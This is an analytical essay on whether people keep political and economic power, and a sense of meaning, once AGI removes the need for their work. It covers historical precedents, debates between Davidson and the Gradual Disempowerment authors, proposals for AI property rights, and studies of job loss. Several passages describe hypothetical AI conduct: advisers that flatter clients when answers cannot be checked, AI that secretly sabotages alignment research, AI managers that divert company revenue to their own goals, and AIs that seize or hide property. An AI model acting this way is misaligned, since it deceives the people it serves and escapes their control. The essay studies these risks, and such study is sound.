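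In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2014), Massimiliano Onorato, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage studied the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. They argue that railways made it possible to move and supply armies of millions, and that precision weapons later made such armies less useful. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Scheve and Stasavage compare 20 countries over two centuries and find that governments taxed the rich most heavily after drafting much of the population to fight, while extending the vote had much less effect. The top rate of American income tax, for example, rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918.

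People also gained votes in wartime. Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women in 1918. The United States lowered the voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, when it was drafting 18-year-olds for Vietnam, and campaigners argued that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. These cases don't prove that military service was decisive. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a major war, and France, which lost more than a million men in the First World War, did not give women the vote until 1944.

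What happened after conscription ended is more relevant to AGI. Britain stopped calling men up in 1960 and the United States ended the draft in 1973, but neither government then took the vote away from young people. The top rate of American income tax did fall, from 70 per cent in 1980 to 28 per cent in 1988, for many reasons, including worries about slow growth. But it is easier for a government to withdraw a benefit that it has to renew in every budget than to take away the right to vote. Young people also kept working and paying taxes, so the government still needed them.

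### Why states built schools

In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), the political scientist Agustina Paglayan uses data on 109 countries over 200 years to compare the timing of public schooling and democracy. On average, states began to run primary schools about a century before democracy, and in three quarters of the countries that became democratic, most people already had access to primary education. Democracy usually made little difference to enrolment. Paglayan doubts that most of the growth of public schooling can be explained by either of two common accounts, that industry needed workers who could read or that newly enfranchised voters demanded education for their children.

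*Education or Indoctrination?* (2022) argues that rulers built schools largely to teach obedience. Primary schooling in Europe and Latin America expanded faster after civil wars. After Chile's government defeated a rebellion in 1859, it expanded schooling in the provinces that had rebelled. Employers' needs don't easily explain this, but it is difficult to establish motives from enrolment figures, and a government might want both skilled workers and obedient subjects.

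If Paglayan is right, a government that didn't need workers might keep building schools. Parents could take this as a sign that they still mattered to the state, even though the schools were meant to make their children obedient. The schools would be at risk only if the government found a cheaper way to secure obedience, such as automated surveillance.

### People who were needed and had no power

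In 1860, nearly four million people were enslaved in the United States. They grew most of the cotton that made up more than half of the country's exports. They could not vote, and their numbers added to their owners' power, because the Constitution counted three fifths of them when it divided seats in Congress among the states.

People can even be coerced because their labor is needed. The economist Evsey Domar argued in 1970 that landowners impose slavery or serfdom where land is plentiful and workers are scarce, since free workers could leave and farm for themselves. But scarcity doesn't always lead to coercion. After the Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, peasants in much of western Europe gained higher wages and more freedom, while lords in eastern Europe later tightened serfdom.

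The American South also shows that people can lose rights while others still need their work. Black men voted in large numbers after the Civil War, and some won seats in Congress. Southern states then used violence, poll taxes and literacy tests to stop them from voting. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 1,300 in 1904, though its plantations depended on Black workers as much as before. Black southerners were no longer protected because the federal government had stopped enforcing their rights.

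Colonial rulers also relied on people they excluded from power. More than a million Indians served Britain in the First World War. In 1919, Britain gave a small minority of Indians a limited vote, and its troops killed hundreds of unarmed people at Amritsar.

These cases show that people don't always have power when others need them, though being needed can help them gain it. South Africa's mines relied on Black workers for about a century while the government denied them the vote. After the government recognised Black trade unions in 1979, strikes helped end apartheid, along with sanctions and unrest in the townships. Black South Africans' work gave them leverage once they could organise and refuse to do it. People replaced by AGI might have no work to refuse, even if they were free to organise.

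### The power of retired people

Retired people, by contrast, do little paid work, yet governments spend heavily on them. In 1996, American governments at all levels spent more than $21,000 on each person aged 65 or over and less than $4,000 on each person under 25. Between 1950 and 1996, the elderly share of the population grew 1.6-fold, while federal spending on the elderly as a share of the economy grew sevenfold. In *Social Security, Retirement, and the Single-Mindedness of the Electorate*, Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin (2003) conclude that old people had become more powerful as well as more numerous.

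One theory is that old people are powerful partly because they don't work. A nurse and a farmer who are both 40 may want better child care, but the nurse also cares about nurses' pay and the farmer about farm subsidies. Once they retire, both can concentrate on pensions and health care. In a model of this theory, old people get larger pensions because they concentrate on fewer issues, and the larger pensions encourage more of them to retire. Of the 73 countries with suitable data, 55 had pension rules that encouraged people to stop working.

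An earlier version of the argument put more emphasis on time. Writing to politicians, attending meetings and persuading neighbours all take time, and people who would earn little by working give up less income when they spend an hour on these activities. Low productivity at work is therefore an advantage in politics, which is nearly the opposite of what the argument from dependence predicts.

On this view, the full-time activists Duvenaud expects could be formidable, because they would lose no wages by campaigning and would not be divided by occupation.

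But the earlier model also implies that free time helps a group only if its opponents have less of it. The model assumes that two groups with equal free time get nothing from each other. Pensioners do well because the people who pay for their pensions are busy working. After AGI, the owners of AI companies could also be free all day and have AI systems do their lobbying.

Pensioners also benefit because young workers expect to grow old, which gives them some reason to protect a pension system they hope to use themselves. A wealthy shareholder in an AI company has much less reason to expect to live on a state income one day.

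The theory fits the way many pension systems work, but that is fairly weak evidence. Voters may instead think pensioners have earned their money, since in 85 per cent of the programmes benefits rise with the taxes a person has paid. Someone who had never had a job couldn't say they had earned benefits that way. Unemployed people also have plenty of free time, but they tend to vote less than people with jobs.

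Vlandas, in *From Gerontocracy to Gerontonomia*, uses surveys and studies of government spending to describe what voters outside the labour market want. Older people tend to oppose pension cuts, and they care less than others about unemployment, growth and education. Vlandas argues that governments follow their wishes, so ageing democracies spend more on pensions, invest too little and stagnate. Much of this evidence is correlational, and older people differ from younger ones in more than employment. Still, the evidence shows that governments listen to voters whose work they don't need. A jobless electorate might defend its income just as well, but it might also neglect issues that don't immediately affect that income.

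### How closely the past resembles AGI

Most of these studies looked at people trying to gain power they didn't yet have. The findings on oil apply most directly to people living under an autocracy when AGI arrives, and their prospects look poor. There is less evidence about whether citizens of a democracy would lose rights they already hold. Norway and the end of conscription suggest that such rights can outlast the need that helped people win them. Louisiana shows that they can disappear within a few years if nobody enforces them. Venezuela is harder to interpret, because oil money supported an elected government there for four decades from 1958, but democracy then broke down while the country was still living on oil.

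Former conscripts, like pensioners, lived among people who worked, so neither group is good evidence of what would happen to a whole population without jobs. Special taxes on wages pay for 97 per cent of the pension programmes that Mulligan and Sala-i-Martin examined. If nobody earned much, the money would have to come from the owners of AI, who might resist taxation more effectively than millions of separate employees.

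Rulers have needed people's obedience as well as their labour. They may have made many past concessions to secure that obedience, including some of the extensions of the vote that Acemoglu and Robinson describe. Unlike the power to strike, the power to disobey doesn't depend on having a job.

The small Gulf monarchies may be the closest precedent for human economic irrelevance after AGI. Nearly nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work and have almost no political rights. Qatari citizens live well on income from oil and gas that very few of them help to produce. Before oil, rulers in Kuwait and Qatar depended on local merchants for revenue and had to consult them. Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil made both governments less accountable to those merchants. In Kuwait, many merchants gave up political influence and became very rich.

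For Qatari citizens, losing economic importance has meant comfort without much power, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. This arrangement has been stable partly because Qatar has few citizens and a great deal of money. But its rulers still rely on human soldiers and officials, millions of foreign workers, and customers abroad. A government with AGI might be able to do without most of them.

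## Whether ownership and loyal AI could keep people in control

Qatari citizens live comfortably on oil and gas that foreigners extract for them. Tom Davidson starts *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, his reply to Kulveit and colleagues, from the possibility that people might live the same way after AGI, on machines they own. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that the machines' earnings would go to their human owners. If wages fell from 60 per cent of national income to nothing, people would still receive all of that income, now as profits.

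Davidson doubts that much would change if AI systems started to earn money for themselves. Anyone with money can build more compute, so AI systems would compete with one another until their pay barely covered the cost of running them. An AI that earned $1,000 a month and spent $990 on computing would have only $10 left to spend. If AI systems earned much more than their costs, governments could tax them at over 50 per cent and give the money to people.

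People's spending would then shape culture as well. AI might write nearly all the songs and films, but it would write them for human customers. Davidson admits that some products would exploit people's weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. He expects people who avoid such products to do visibly better in life, and others to copy them. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that customers get their tastes from culture, so whoever produces most of it can change what people want to buy. For example, he said, anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan influence American right-wing debate, and even Elon Musk, although the accounts' owners have almost no money. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, so they would control this influence too.

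Finally, if AI is aligned, even someone who understands nothing about the new economy could have an assistant that invests for her, warns her about threats and bargains on her behalf. Davidson concludes that, barring unlikely circumstances, everybody could lose power only if AI were misaligned. He guesses that total disempowerment with well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power among people or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. His estimate comes from rough notes he wrote in a couple of days, so it is weak evidence, but his reasoning is worth addressing.

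### Who would own the machines

"People" in this argument means humanity as a whole, and most of humanity owns very little. According to the *World Inequality Report 2026*, the richest tenth of adults own about three quarters of the world's wealth and the poorest half own about 2 per cent. Federal Reserve figures for 2025 show that the poorer half of US households hold only about 1 per cent of household-owned shares and mutual funds. Many families' main asset is the home they live in, which doesn't pay them an income.

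Suppose a woman earns $50,000 a year and has $10,000 in an index fund. AGI then eliminates her job and increases the fund's value twentyfold. At a return of 5 per cent, her $200,000 brings in $10,000 a year, a fifth of her old wage. Her neighbour, who started with $10 million in the same fund, now receives $10 million a year. Cheaper goods might make up for some of the woman's loss, but her share of the economy's total income has fallen sharply.

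Davidson accepts this. He says only a small fraction of people own substantial capital, and he expects economic power to become much more concentrated. On this point he nearly agrees with Drago and Laine. He disagrees with Kulveit and colleagues about whether the last few owners would also lose power.

Laine argues that this concentration would also be hard to reverse. Today, money often fails to buy results because it is hard to find the right people and persuade them to work for you. Jeff Bezos founded Blue Origin two years before Elon Musk founded SpaceX and had far more money for most of that time, yet SpaceX pulled well ahead. After AGI, a rich investor could instead run as many copies of the best AI engineer as he could afford. Laine expects most routes from obscurity to power to close, including starting a company and making a scientific discovery, though politics may stay open longer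 because voters want human politicians.

A newcomer could hire the same AI engineers as a billionaire, but she would have to borrow the money, and a lender who also had AI engineers could pursue her idea without her. Redistribution could restore social mobility, but Laine doubts it would happen, citing the historian Walter Scheidel's conclusion that great reductions in inequality have come from wars, revolutions, collapsing states and plagues.

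### What happened to the landowners

Even people who start out owning nearly everything can miss out on a new source of wealth. Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, who before the Industrial Revolution had the land and political connections and knew many of the entrepreneurs. He says most of the new wealth still went to others. He told 80,000 Hours that, as far as he understands, the aristocrats became slightly poorer in absolute terms while the country became much richer.

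There is good reason to think this could happen again. The new wealth came from factories and railways, and owning farmland didn't give anyone a share in them. Mill owners who could expand out of their own profits didn't need landowners' money. Modern investors can spread their savings across the whole stock market, but index funds hold listed companies, and the fastest growth may happen in unlisted ones. When Duvenaud gave his interview, published in January 2026, ordinary investors couldn't buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI.

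Even small losses of wealth to newcomers add up. Suppose the original owners start with the whole economy and lose a tenth of their share every time it doubles. After seven doublings, they own 48 per cent of an economy 128 times as large, so they are 61 times as rich but have lost more than half of their relative power. If they lost only a hundredth of their share at each doubling, it would take 69 doublings to halve it, which is far more growth than the Earth has room for. The threat to owners therefore depends heavily on how much of their share they lose at each doubling, and nobody knows how much that would be.

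British landowners did better than Duvenaud suggests. Many leased out the coal under their fields, invested in canals or owned land that cities grew over. According to the historian W. D. Rubinstein, more than half of Britain's richest men were landowners until about 1880, a century after the Industrial Revolution began. Cheap American grain then drove down farm rents, and from 1894 the government taxed large estates more heavily when their owners died. Some families remained extremely rich anyway, including the Grosvenors, who own much of Mayfair and Belgravia and are still among the wealthiest people in the country. Aristocrats lost their political dominance over several generations, and much more completely than they lost their money.

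The mill owners who replaced the aristocrats were people with a legal right to keep what they earned, whereas steam engines could not own anything. As long as AI systems are property, they resemble the engines more than the mill owners, and the wealth that existing shareholders miss out on would go to other people, such as the founders of AI companies. Today's owners might also have loyal AI advisers to help them choose investments, which the aristocrats lacked. The comparison is fairly good evidence that most of today's owners could lose their position. For it to be evidence that humanity could lose its position too, AI systems would have to be able to keep wealth for themselves.

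### Whether idle owners would keep their property

Duvenaud compares people who own an economy they neither run nor understand to a "useless head of state". They would legally own everything, but they would depend on courts, officials and police to honour that ownership, and none of these would need anything from them.

People could lose their property even if nobody abolished private property. A family living on an acre of land worth $100,000, with a 1 per cent property tax, would owe $1,000 a year. If data centres bid the land's value up to $10 million, the tax would rise to $100,000 a year and the family would have to sell. Duvenaud points out that some people already defend such taxes because they push older people out of houses that are too big for them. The family would at least leave with $10 million, but that wouldn't help much if land had become just as expensive everywhere else.

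In the interview, Wiblin suggested that people would by then have secured an agreement leaving them a good part of the Earth, since this would take almost nothing from machines that could use the far greater resources of space. Duvenaud asked who would make the agreement. He compared people to monkeys in a forest beside a growing city. The monkeys may be safe if one government decides to protect the forest. Without such a government, each new neighbour gains by clearing a few more trees, even though nobody set out to destroy the forest.

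A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* told Davidson that people would depend on the state much more once they lived on investments and benefits. Davidson asked why, since people already rely on the state to protect their property and enforce their contracts. The co-author replied that someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but a pensioner who loses their pension may starve. This is a good reason to think losing property would be more dangerous after AGI, but it doesn't show that governments would be more likely to take it.

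The same co-author mentioned the British tax office, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, which still collects money in the name of a king who has almost no say in how the government spends it. Ownership could become a similar formality. Another reader objected that English kings didn't lose their power through subtle drift. Parliament's supporters fought a civil war and beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne in 1688. Later monarchs gave up power partly because they remembered this. The reader thought an AI equivalent would look more like a violent takeover than gradual disempowerment.

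The objection is right about how kings lost power, but people can own something without controlling it, and many already do. A teacher whose pension fund holds shares in 3,000 companies has no influence over any of them. If AI managers ran those companies, she might receive larger payments and still have no say in what the companies did. Davidson's reply is most convincing about what she could do with the money once she received it.

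### Whether AI systems would hold wealth of their own

Davidson sees no competitive reason for AI systems to own anything. A company that wants its AI to make as much money as possible can let it work without supervision and still keep the profits. If he is right, people could let AI make every business decision and still own the companies.

Duvenaud thinks this arrangement would be unstable. If AI systems became the most productive and charismatic members of society, he doubts that people could deny them legal rights forever. Some AI systems might also campaign for those rights.

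People could also lose control of wealth without any change in the law. An AI running a company might keep spending the company's revenue on chips and electricity, and the owners might be unable to tell useful investment from spending that mainly served the AI's own purposes. The company could deduct both kinds of spending from its taxes. A critic raised this possibility with Davidson, who called it interesting. The critic also disputed Davidson's claim that competition would leave AI systems with nothing to save. By that reasoning, the critic said, companies could never grow, yet some earn more than their costs because of their size or customer networks, and reinvest the difference. Davidson conceded that AI systems would probably earn slightly more than it cost to run them.

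Legal reforms unrelated to AI welfare might lead in the same direction. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose a new kind of company that people would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued, so courts would know whom to hold responsible when an AI caused harm. In a footnote, they suggest that the owner of a successful company might pay its AI managers "salaries" by letting them use some of the company's assets for their own goals. They answer worries about gradual disempowerment by saying that governments could tax these companies and people would still have the vote. But this answer assumes that votes would keep their force, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt would happen once governments stopped needing voters.

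Davidson's position would look weaker if a country let AI systems hold assets that no person could withdraw, or if owners began to let AI managers spend company money freely. It would look much stronger if AI did most of the work and people could still empty every account.

### Property rights for AI

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people would be safer if AI systems could own property, make contracts and sue. Current law, they say, leaves people and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other, whatever the other side does. With these rights, the two sides could make many small trades and build a relationship that both would want to continue. The proposal relies on AI systems still wanting to buy human labour.

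Guive Assadi, chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers, tries to do without that assumption in *The case for AI property rights*. He asks why the rest of the United States doesn't seize Alaska, which has about $1 trillion of property that the federal government doesn't own. The other 49 states could change the constitution to make it legal, and they would win any war. Assadi thinks they hold back mainly because everybody else would wonder who was next, and would stop working and investing. He cites Russia after 1917, where the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories and industrial output fell by 80 per cent. But Russia was also fighting a civil war, so confiscation can't account for the whole collapse.

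Suppose there are three generations of AI, and the newest could easily take everything people own. The oldest is still useful but expects to be obsolete soon. If the newest robbed people for being useless, the oldest would expect the same treatment and might refuse to work or hide what it had. The newest might then lose more than it gained. People could therefore be safe even if no AI cared about them and nobody needed their work.

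Daniel Filan interviewed Assadi for episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast on AI safety. He thought AI systems could agree on a narrower rule and take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that this rule would threaten anyone who expected to retire or become obsolete. But powerful AI systems that could keep upgrading themselves would not expect to become obsolete, so they would have no reason to worry about the precedent. Assadi suggested that people could then upgrade themselves too, but Filan pointed out that engineers can design AI systems to be easy to upgrade, unlike human brains.

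Filan also asked why people kill pigs, when this sets a bad example for any AI that might become as far above us as we are above pigs. Assadi answered that pigs can't understand a trade or respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never thought about the example they are setting. He prefers to compare people with a man selling ice cream on a beach, who understands little of how Amazon works but doesn't have his ice cream taken by Amazon. But Filan observed that most people who work on the risks of AI eat meat, and they have certainly thought about the example it sets. Fear of setting a precedent doesn't seem to affect their behaviour much.

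Filan also worried that one theft could set off others. If 200 powerful AIs each had an independent 0.5 per cent chance of starting to seize property, the chance that at least one would start would be 63 per cent. Assadi thought that the others might police it, but his own example of the Cherokees shows how this can fail. They had adopted modern farming and a government modelled on the American one, and they had treaties with the United States. Settlers invaded their land anyway, and in 1838 the federal government expelled the Cherokees under a policy that Andrew Jackson had begun as president. Assadi argues that the expulsion was irrational because it taught other tribes not to trust American promises. If he is right, a powerful group may take property even when it would do better to respect it.

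A company also has no clear reason to spend billions on an AI that could keep its own wages. Assadi answers that companies would train AI systems to hand over most of their pay voluntarily, or would keep a stake in their earnings. Filan replies that anyone who can train an AI to give away its wages can probably train it not to steal, which makes the property rights unnecessary. Assadi thinks the rights would matter later, after many generations of AI had drifted from the values of the first.

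He concedes that the proposal wouldn't work against a single AI, or a tightly coordinated group of AIs, that quickly outgrew the rest of the economy and needed nobody's cooperation. He also expects AI systems to own most property eventually, because they would earn more and invest it. So at best, people would keep what they have while their share of the world's wealth shrank. Davidson, by contrast, hopes that people will go on receiving nearly all of the income.

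### Competition among a few powerful people

Davidson expects the few dozen people at the top to cooperate before they lose control to machines, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and could punish anyone who broke an agreement. In the worst case, he suggests, they could shelter in bunkers while their AI delegates fought over the economy, then come out to collect their share.

One co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* replied that a leader might knowingly accept a bad bargain, in which he would be rich and powerful for a hundred years and his AI would then take over and do as it pleased. If this gave him an advantage, his rivals might need to accept similar terms to survive that long. Davidson objected that the leader would do better to hand over to an AI that represented him, unless the AI that best helped him win also demanded more in return.

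Rivals can fail to cooperate even when each would gain from it. Two countries may both want to slow down, but each may want the other to slow down more, and there is no obviously fair way to divide the benefits. Each would also have to check that the other was keeping its word. Davidson himself describes this difficulty when he tries to make the best case for the opposing view. One country's AI would have to examine the other's training data and code, and the second country would fear that the AI was stealing its secrets.

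In his case for the other side, there are about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs. Two rivals need only one agreement, while 20 companies form 190 pairs that might distrust each other. The more concentrated power becomes, the easier it should be for the people who hold it to keep AI under human control, but the same concentration would leave everyone else with no say.

One could judge how strong the competition is by counting the developers near the frontier and checking whether they accept limits that put them at a disadvantage. An agreement that survived after one party had a chance to win by breaking it would be good evidence for Davidson's view, but public promises to be careful would be very weak evidence.

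### AI that is only partly loyal

Gradual disempowerment seems most likely if AI doesn't try to seize power but doesn't fully serve people either. An AI adviser, for example, might give accurate answers when its client could check them and flattering ones when the client couldn't. Davidson doubts that AI would stay like this for long, because companies could set millions of AIs to work on alignment, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as people. If these AIs were loyal enough to make progress, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they secretly sabotaged the work, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover.

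But people might have a solution and not use it. If the more loyal AI was slower or more expensive, a company that chose it could lose to competitors. Customers might also prefer a less loyal AI that flatters them. *Who's in Charge?* hints at this already, since its users gave high ratings to potentially disempowering conversations. Arguing against his own view, Davidson imagines people who can stay competitive only by using AI that diverts over 99 per cent of the value it creates to its own ends and gives them the rest. He finds this scenario coherent but doesn't expect things to go that far.

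AI may be much more loyal about money than about politics, because an investor finds out within a few years whether her assistant has lost her savings, while a voter may never find out that his assistant steered him away from a candidate who would have served him better. Governments may also not want voters to have fully loyal assistants. Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that no government is likely to let AI help people organise effectively against it, so officials could have AI that does whatever they ask while everyone else uses "hobbled civilian versions".

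Researchers could test Davidson's view by comparing how AI systems behave on tasks that people can check and on tasks that they can't, using later evidence to score the second kind. If the gap narrowed as AI did more of the alignment research, partial loyalty would seem temporary. If the gap stayed the same, or if customers who knew about it kept choosing the flattering model, partial loyalty would seem more likely to last.

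### Correcting the damage in time

Davidson thinks most of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait. People would have years to respond to it, whereas a coup might give them only one chance. He also expects them to understand the problem far better once it has begun, and they would have AI to help them.

This is reasonable if people can still act when they notice the problem. Those who lose their jobs first would notice early, but they would have lost some of their leverage by then. The owners and officials best placed to help would be gaining from the change. The problem is worse if power becomes concentrated, which Davidson also forecasts as likely, because the few who have it may see nothing to correct.

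People might also stop seeing the loss of control as a problem. One co-author was most worried about a culture in which it seemed right to hand power to AI as quickly as possible, more than about the lack of a basic income. A reader compared this with the court of Louis XVI, which read Voltaire even though his ideas threatened it, because no defender of the aristocracy was nearly as witty. The reader thought AI would remove this disadvantage: if supporters of human control paid for only 1 per cent of what AI wrote, their material might still be as entertaining as the rest, and people could choose the ideas they preferred. That assumes people would see both kinds of material, which would depend on whoever decided what appeared on their screens.

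Labour's falling share of income could be an early test. If AI clearly began to drive the fall, and governments responded by taxing capital more or spreading its ownership, that would support Davidson's confidence. If the winners of several elections promised to do this and didn't, that would be a bad sign, because voters would have failed to get these policies while most of them still had jobs and could go on strike.

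## Why not being needed feels like losing control

Restrepo's claim that after AGI "we would not be missed" is about output, but many people would find it upsetting even if their income were safe. The economist Joshua Gans (2026) models why this might be in *Replaceable but Employed*. In his model, the harm begins while everybody still has a job.

### A machine that could do the job

Gans assumes that, besides pay, workers care about producing something useful and knowing that it depends on them. If a machine could do a hospital translator's job, her translations would help patients just as much as before, but she could no longer think that the patients would have struggled without her. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Takes the Meaning First* (2026), Gans uses the term "perceived fallback" for what the translator believes would happen without her.

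Suppose, using invented numbers, that the translator's work is worth £200 a day, and that without her the hospital would use old software whose work is worth £50. If the job meant nothing to her, she would want £150 a day to do it. She accepts £20 less because the work is useful, and another 20p less for each pound of the £150 difference she makes, which comes to £30. So she will work for £100 a day.

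Then a company demonstrates a new program that could do £190 worth of translation a day and would cost £110 a day to run.

| Illustrative figures, £ per day | Before the demonstration | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Value of her work | 200 | 200 |
| Difference she makes | 150 | 10 |
| Pay she gives up for making that difference | 30 | 2 |
| Lowest pay she will accept | 100 | 128 |
| What the hospital keeps if she does the work | 100 | 72 |
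| What it would keep with the program, before any licence fee | 80 | 80 |

Before the demonstration, the program couldn't have competed with her. Her translations are as good as ever, but the hospital is now £8 a day better off with the program, before paying for a licence, so the developer can charge up to that much. The hospital and the developer then have £80 a day between them, £20 less than the hospital used to have on its own.

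Gans calls this kind of damage a "meaning externality". An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a decision. Translators at other hospitals will have heard about the demonstration too. The developer pays none of the resulting cost, which falls on employers if they raise wages to keep their translators, and on the translators if wages are fixed. Someone on an old contract at £130 would stay, but the job would be worth £28 a day less to her.

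A more impressive demonstration of a translation program can make translators think less of their own contribution, even though the program translates no better than before. Gans also finds that developers can have reason to automate a meaningful, lower-paid task before a duller one that pays more, because part of their profit comes from removing that meaning.

In the model, losing meaning counts as a harm even if that meaning rested on a mistake, so a truthful demonstration can make people worse off by correcting them. It is also unclear why being replaceable by a machine should hurt more than being replaceable by a colleague, since the translator always knew that the hospital could hire somebody else. Perhaps she thinks of herself as part of a group whose work is needed, and a machine that could replace the whole group threatens that belief in a way that another translator doesn't.

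Another economist's essay, *What if people value their work mattering?*, reaches a similar result by assuming that people care directly about how much an extra hour of their work adds to output. If they need both consumption and a sense of mattering, and neither makes up for a lack of the other, even vast wealth may not compensate them for work that no longer matters. The essay acknowledges that output per extra hour is an imperfect measure of mattering. In the two-job economy described earlier, an hour of haulage adds twice as much to output after AGI, but the haulers would hardly feel they mattered twice as much.

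### Crediting the work to AI

One experiment has come close to testing Gans's mechanism. In *When AI Does the Work*, Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026) asked 1,511 people in the United States and 2,117 in the Netherlands to rate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but some were told that an AI system had written them and others that a human professional had. Those told it was AI found the task slightly less meaningful and were 13 per cent less likely to offer a slogan of their own. The researchers' summary for Brookings reports that about 26 per cent of participants offered one, so the difference was only three or four percentage points.

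Nobody in the experiment lost income or status, so it is unusually good evidence that AI can make people's contributions feel less worthwhile even without those losses. But the participants didn't have careers writing slogans that AI could threaten. They may also have disliked the idea of a machine writing a health campaign, regardless of what it implied about their own usefulness.

Actual machines also seem to have had a small effect. SmarterArticles describes an earlier study by Nikolova and other colleagues of workers in 20 European countries between 2005 and 2020. Robot use rose by 389 per cent on average, and the researchers associated this with a 3.5 per cent fall in how meaningful workers found their jobs.

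### Losing a job and losing control

More than 1,000 people lost their jobs when Mitsubishi cut back its car manufacturing in South Australia in 2004 and 2005. In *The interplay between structure and agency in shaping the mental health consequences* (2013), Anaf, Baum and colleagues interviewed 33 of them twice. Half had worked there for 19 years or more. Most said they felt less in control, but for different reasons. A canteen worker kept applying for jobs, but employers didn't answer her letters. A production worker no longer had a routine to get him up in the morning. A trainer became a full-time student, but felt he had been forced to turn his life upside down.

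Money helped some interviewees keep their sense of control. Those who felt as much in control as before were often financially secure, including a manager with a good redundancy package. But a tradesman whose redundancy payment was also fairly generous became suicidal. He recalled "twiddling my thumbs wondering what I was going to do with myself". The interviews are better evidence of how job loss can take away a sense of control than of how often it does, because the 33 interviewees were volunteers from one company.

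*The mediating role of controllability appraisals and coping strategies on adaptive functioning* (Socastro, Contreras and colleagues, 2022), a larger study in Spain, surveyed 553 employed people and 115 who had lost their jobs within the previous three months. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how capable they felt of solving most of their day-to-day problems. The employed averaged 7.78 and the unemployed 6.90, and the gap was about the same a month later.

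The researchers then fitted a path model, which estimates how well each measurement predicts the next in a proposed chain of causes. Unemployed people felt less in control, people who felt less in control made less effort to see their situation in a better light, and those who made less effort later rated themselves as less resilient. The chain is plausible, but the survey has no ratings from before anyone lost their job, so it can't rule out that people who already felt less capable were more likely to lose theirs. Spain was also in lockdown at the time, and a single question about everyday problems is weak evidence of whether people felt they had any influence over employers or the government.

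### What jobs supply besides pay

The social psychologist Marie Jahoda helped study Marienthal, an Austrian village whose textile factory closed around 1930. In about three quarters of the families, nobody had a job. The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Loans from the village library fell by about half, even though borrowing had become free.

Jahoda later argued that a job gives people several things they may not notice until they lose them. It structures their day, brings them into contact with people outside the family, involves them in a shared purpose, gives them status and an identity, and keeps them regularly active. She called these the latent functions of work. On this account, a person can feel helpless after losing a job even if the state replaces the whole wage, because the money doesn't provide a daily routine or the other things the job did.

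*Which theory is best?* (Janlert and Hammarström, 2009) compared this explanation with others, using a survey of more than 1,000 people who had left school in the same Swedish town in 1981. By the age of 30, those who had been unemployed for over a year in total had about twice the odds of frequent low mood. The researchers then checked how much of this difference remained after they accounted for what unemployed people lack according to each theory. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

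| What the researchers allowed for | Odds ratio, women | Odds ratio, men |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| Lack of control over daily activities | 1.51 | 2.07 |
| Lack of money | 1.65 | 1.30 |
| Jahoda's latent functions | 0.97 | 0.82 |

Jahoda's theory also best explained most of the other health problems, and lack of money was the second-best explanation overall. Time structure and regular activity explained more than status or shared purpose. This finding would be encouraging if it held after AGI, because a choir or a football club can give people a regular schedule even if nobody needs their work.

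But the comparison favoured Jahoda's theory because it used more questions to measure her latent functions than to measure the other theories, and more questions usually explain more. The researchers also gave every unemployed person a score of zero for shared purpose and didn't test whether poor health had caused the unemployment.

Their measure of status included whether people did things that were "important to have done" and whether others appreciated them. A volunteer who runs a food bank might be very useful but have little status, and a celebrity might have high status but be of little use. Because the measure combines the two, the Swedish data can't be used to separate the effect of usefulness from that of status.

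### Retirement

Retired people have also stopped working, but hardly anybody thinks less of them for it. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) used German surveys that followed the same people for years. Unemployed people became considerably more satisfied with their lives when they retired, although they had no job before or after. On average, life satisfaction barely changed for people who retired from a job.

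The researchers think that retirement helped the unemployed because it freed them from the expectation that they should be working. If they are right, much of what hurts about unemployment is lost status, since retiring didn't make anyone more useful to an employer. But retirement may also have helped because a pension is more secure than unemployment benefit, and because pensioners no longer have to apply for jobs or prove to officials that they are looking for work. Those changes would increase their real control over their lives as well as their standing. The study also measured satisfaction, which isn't the same as a sense of control.

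One of the Mitsubishi workers, a 60-year-old former mechanic, told Anaf and colleagues that he had "more control now" that he was retired. Others felt more in control once they received a carer's pension, or benefits that let them volunteer instead of looking for paid work. They had an income and a respectable reason for not having a job, and some were still useful to other people.

Usefulness is the hardest of these losses to isolate. A Mitsubishi section manager who found new work on a 13-week contract called it "more of a baby sitter's role", and it bothered him that he couldn't offer his new employer the best of his skills. He had a job and a wage, but he had lost status as well as the chance to be useful. The slogan experiment separates usefulness from the other losses better than any of the studies of job loss, and the effect in that experiment was small. It could be much larger for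 someone who has spent thirty years becoming good at something.

### The tasks people would rather keep

People don't want to keep every part of their jobs. *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?* (Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American workers about 171 tasks they knew well. The questions, such as whether anything important would change if the worker stopped doing the task, drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them think are pointless. The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it. A rise of one standard deviation in pointlessness went with a rise of 0.39 points in that desire, on a five-point scale. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful, but recording patients' vital signs less so.

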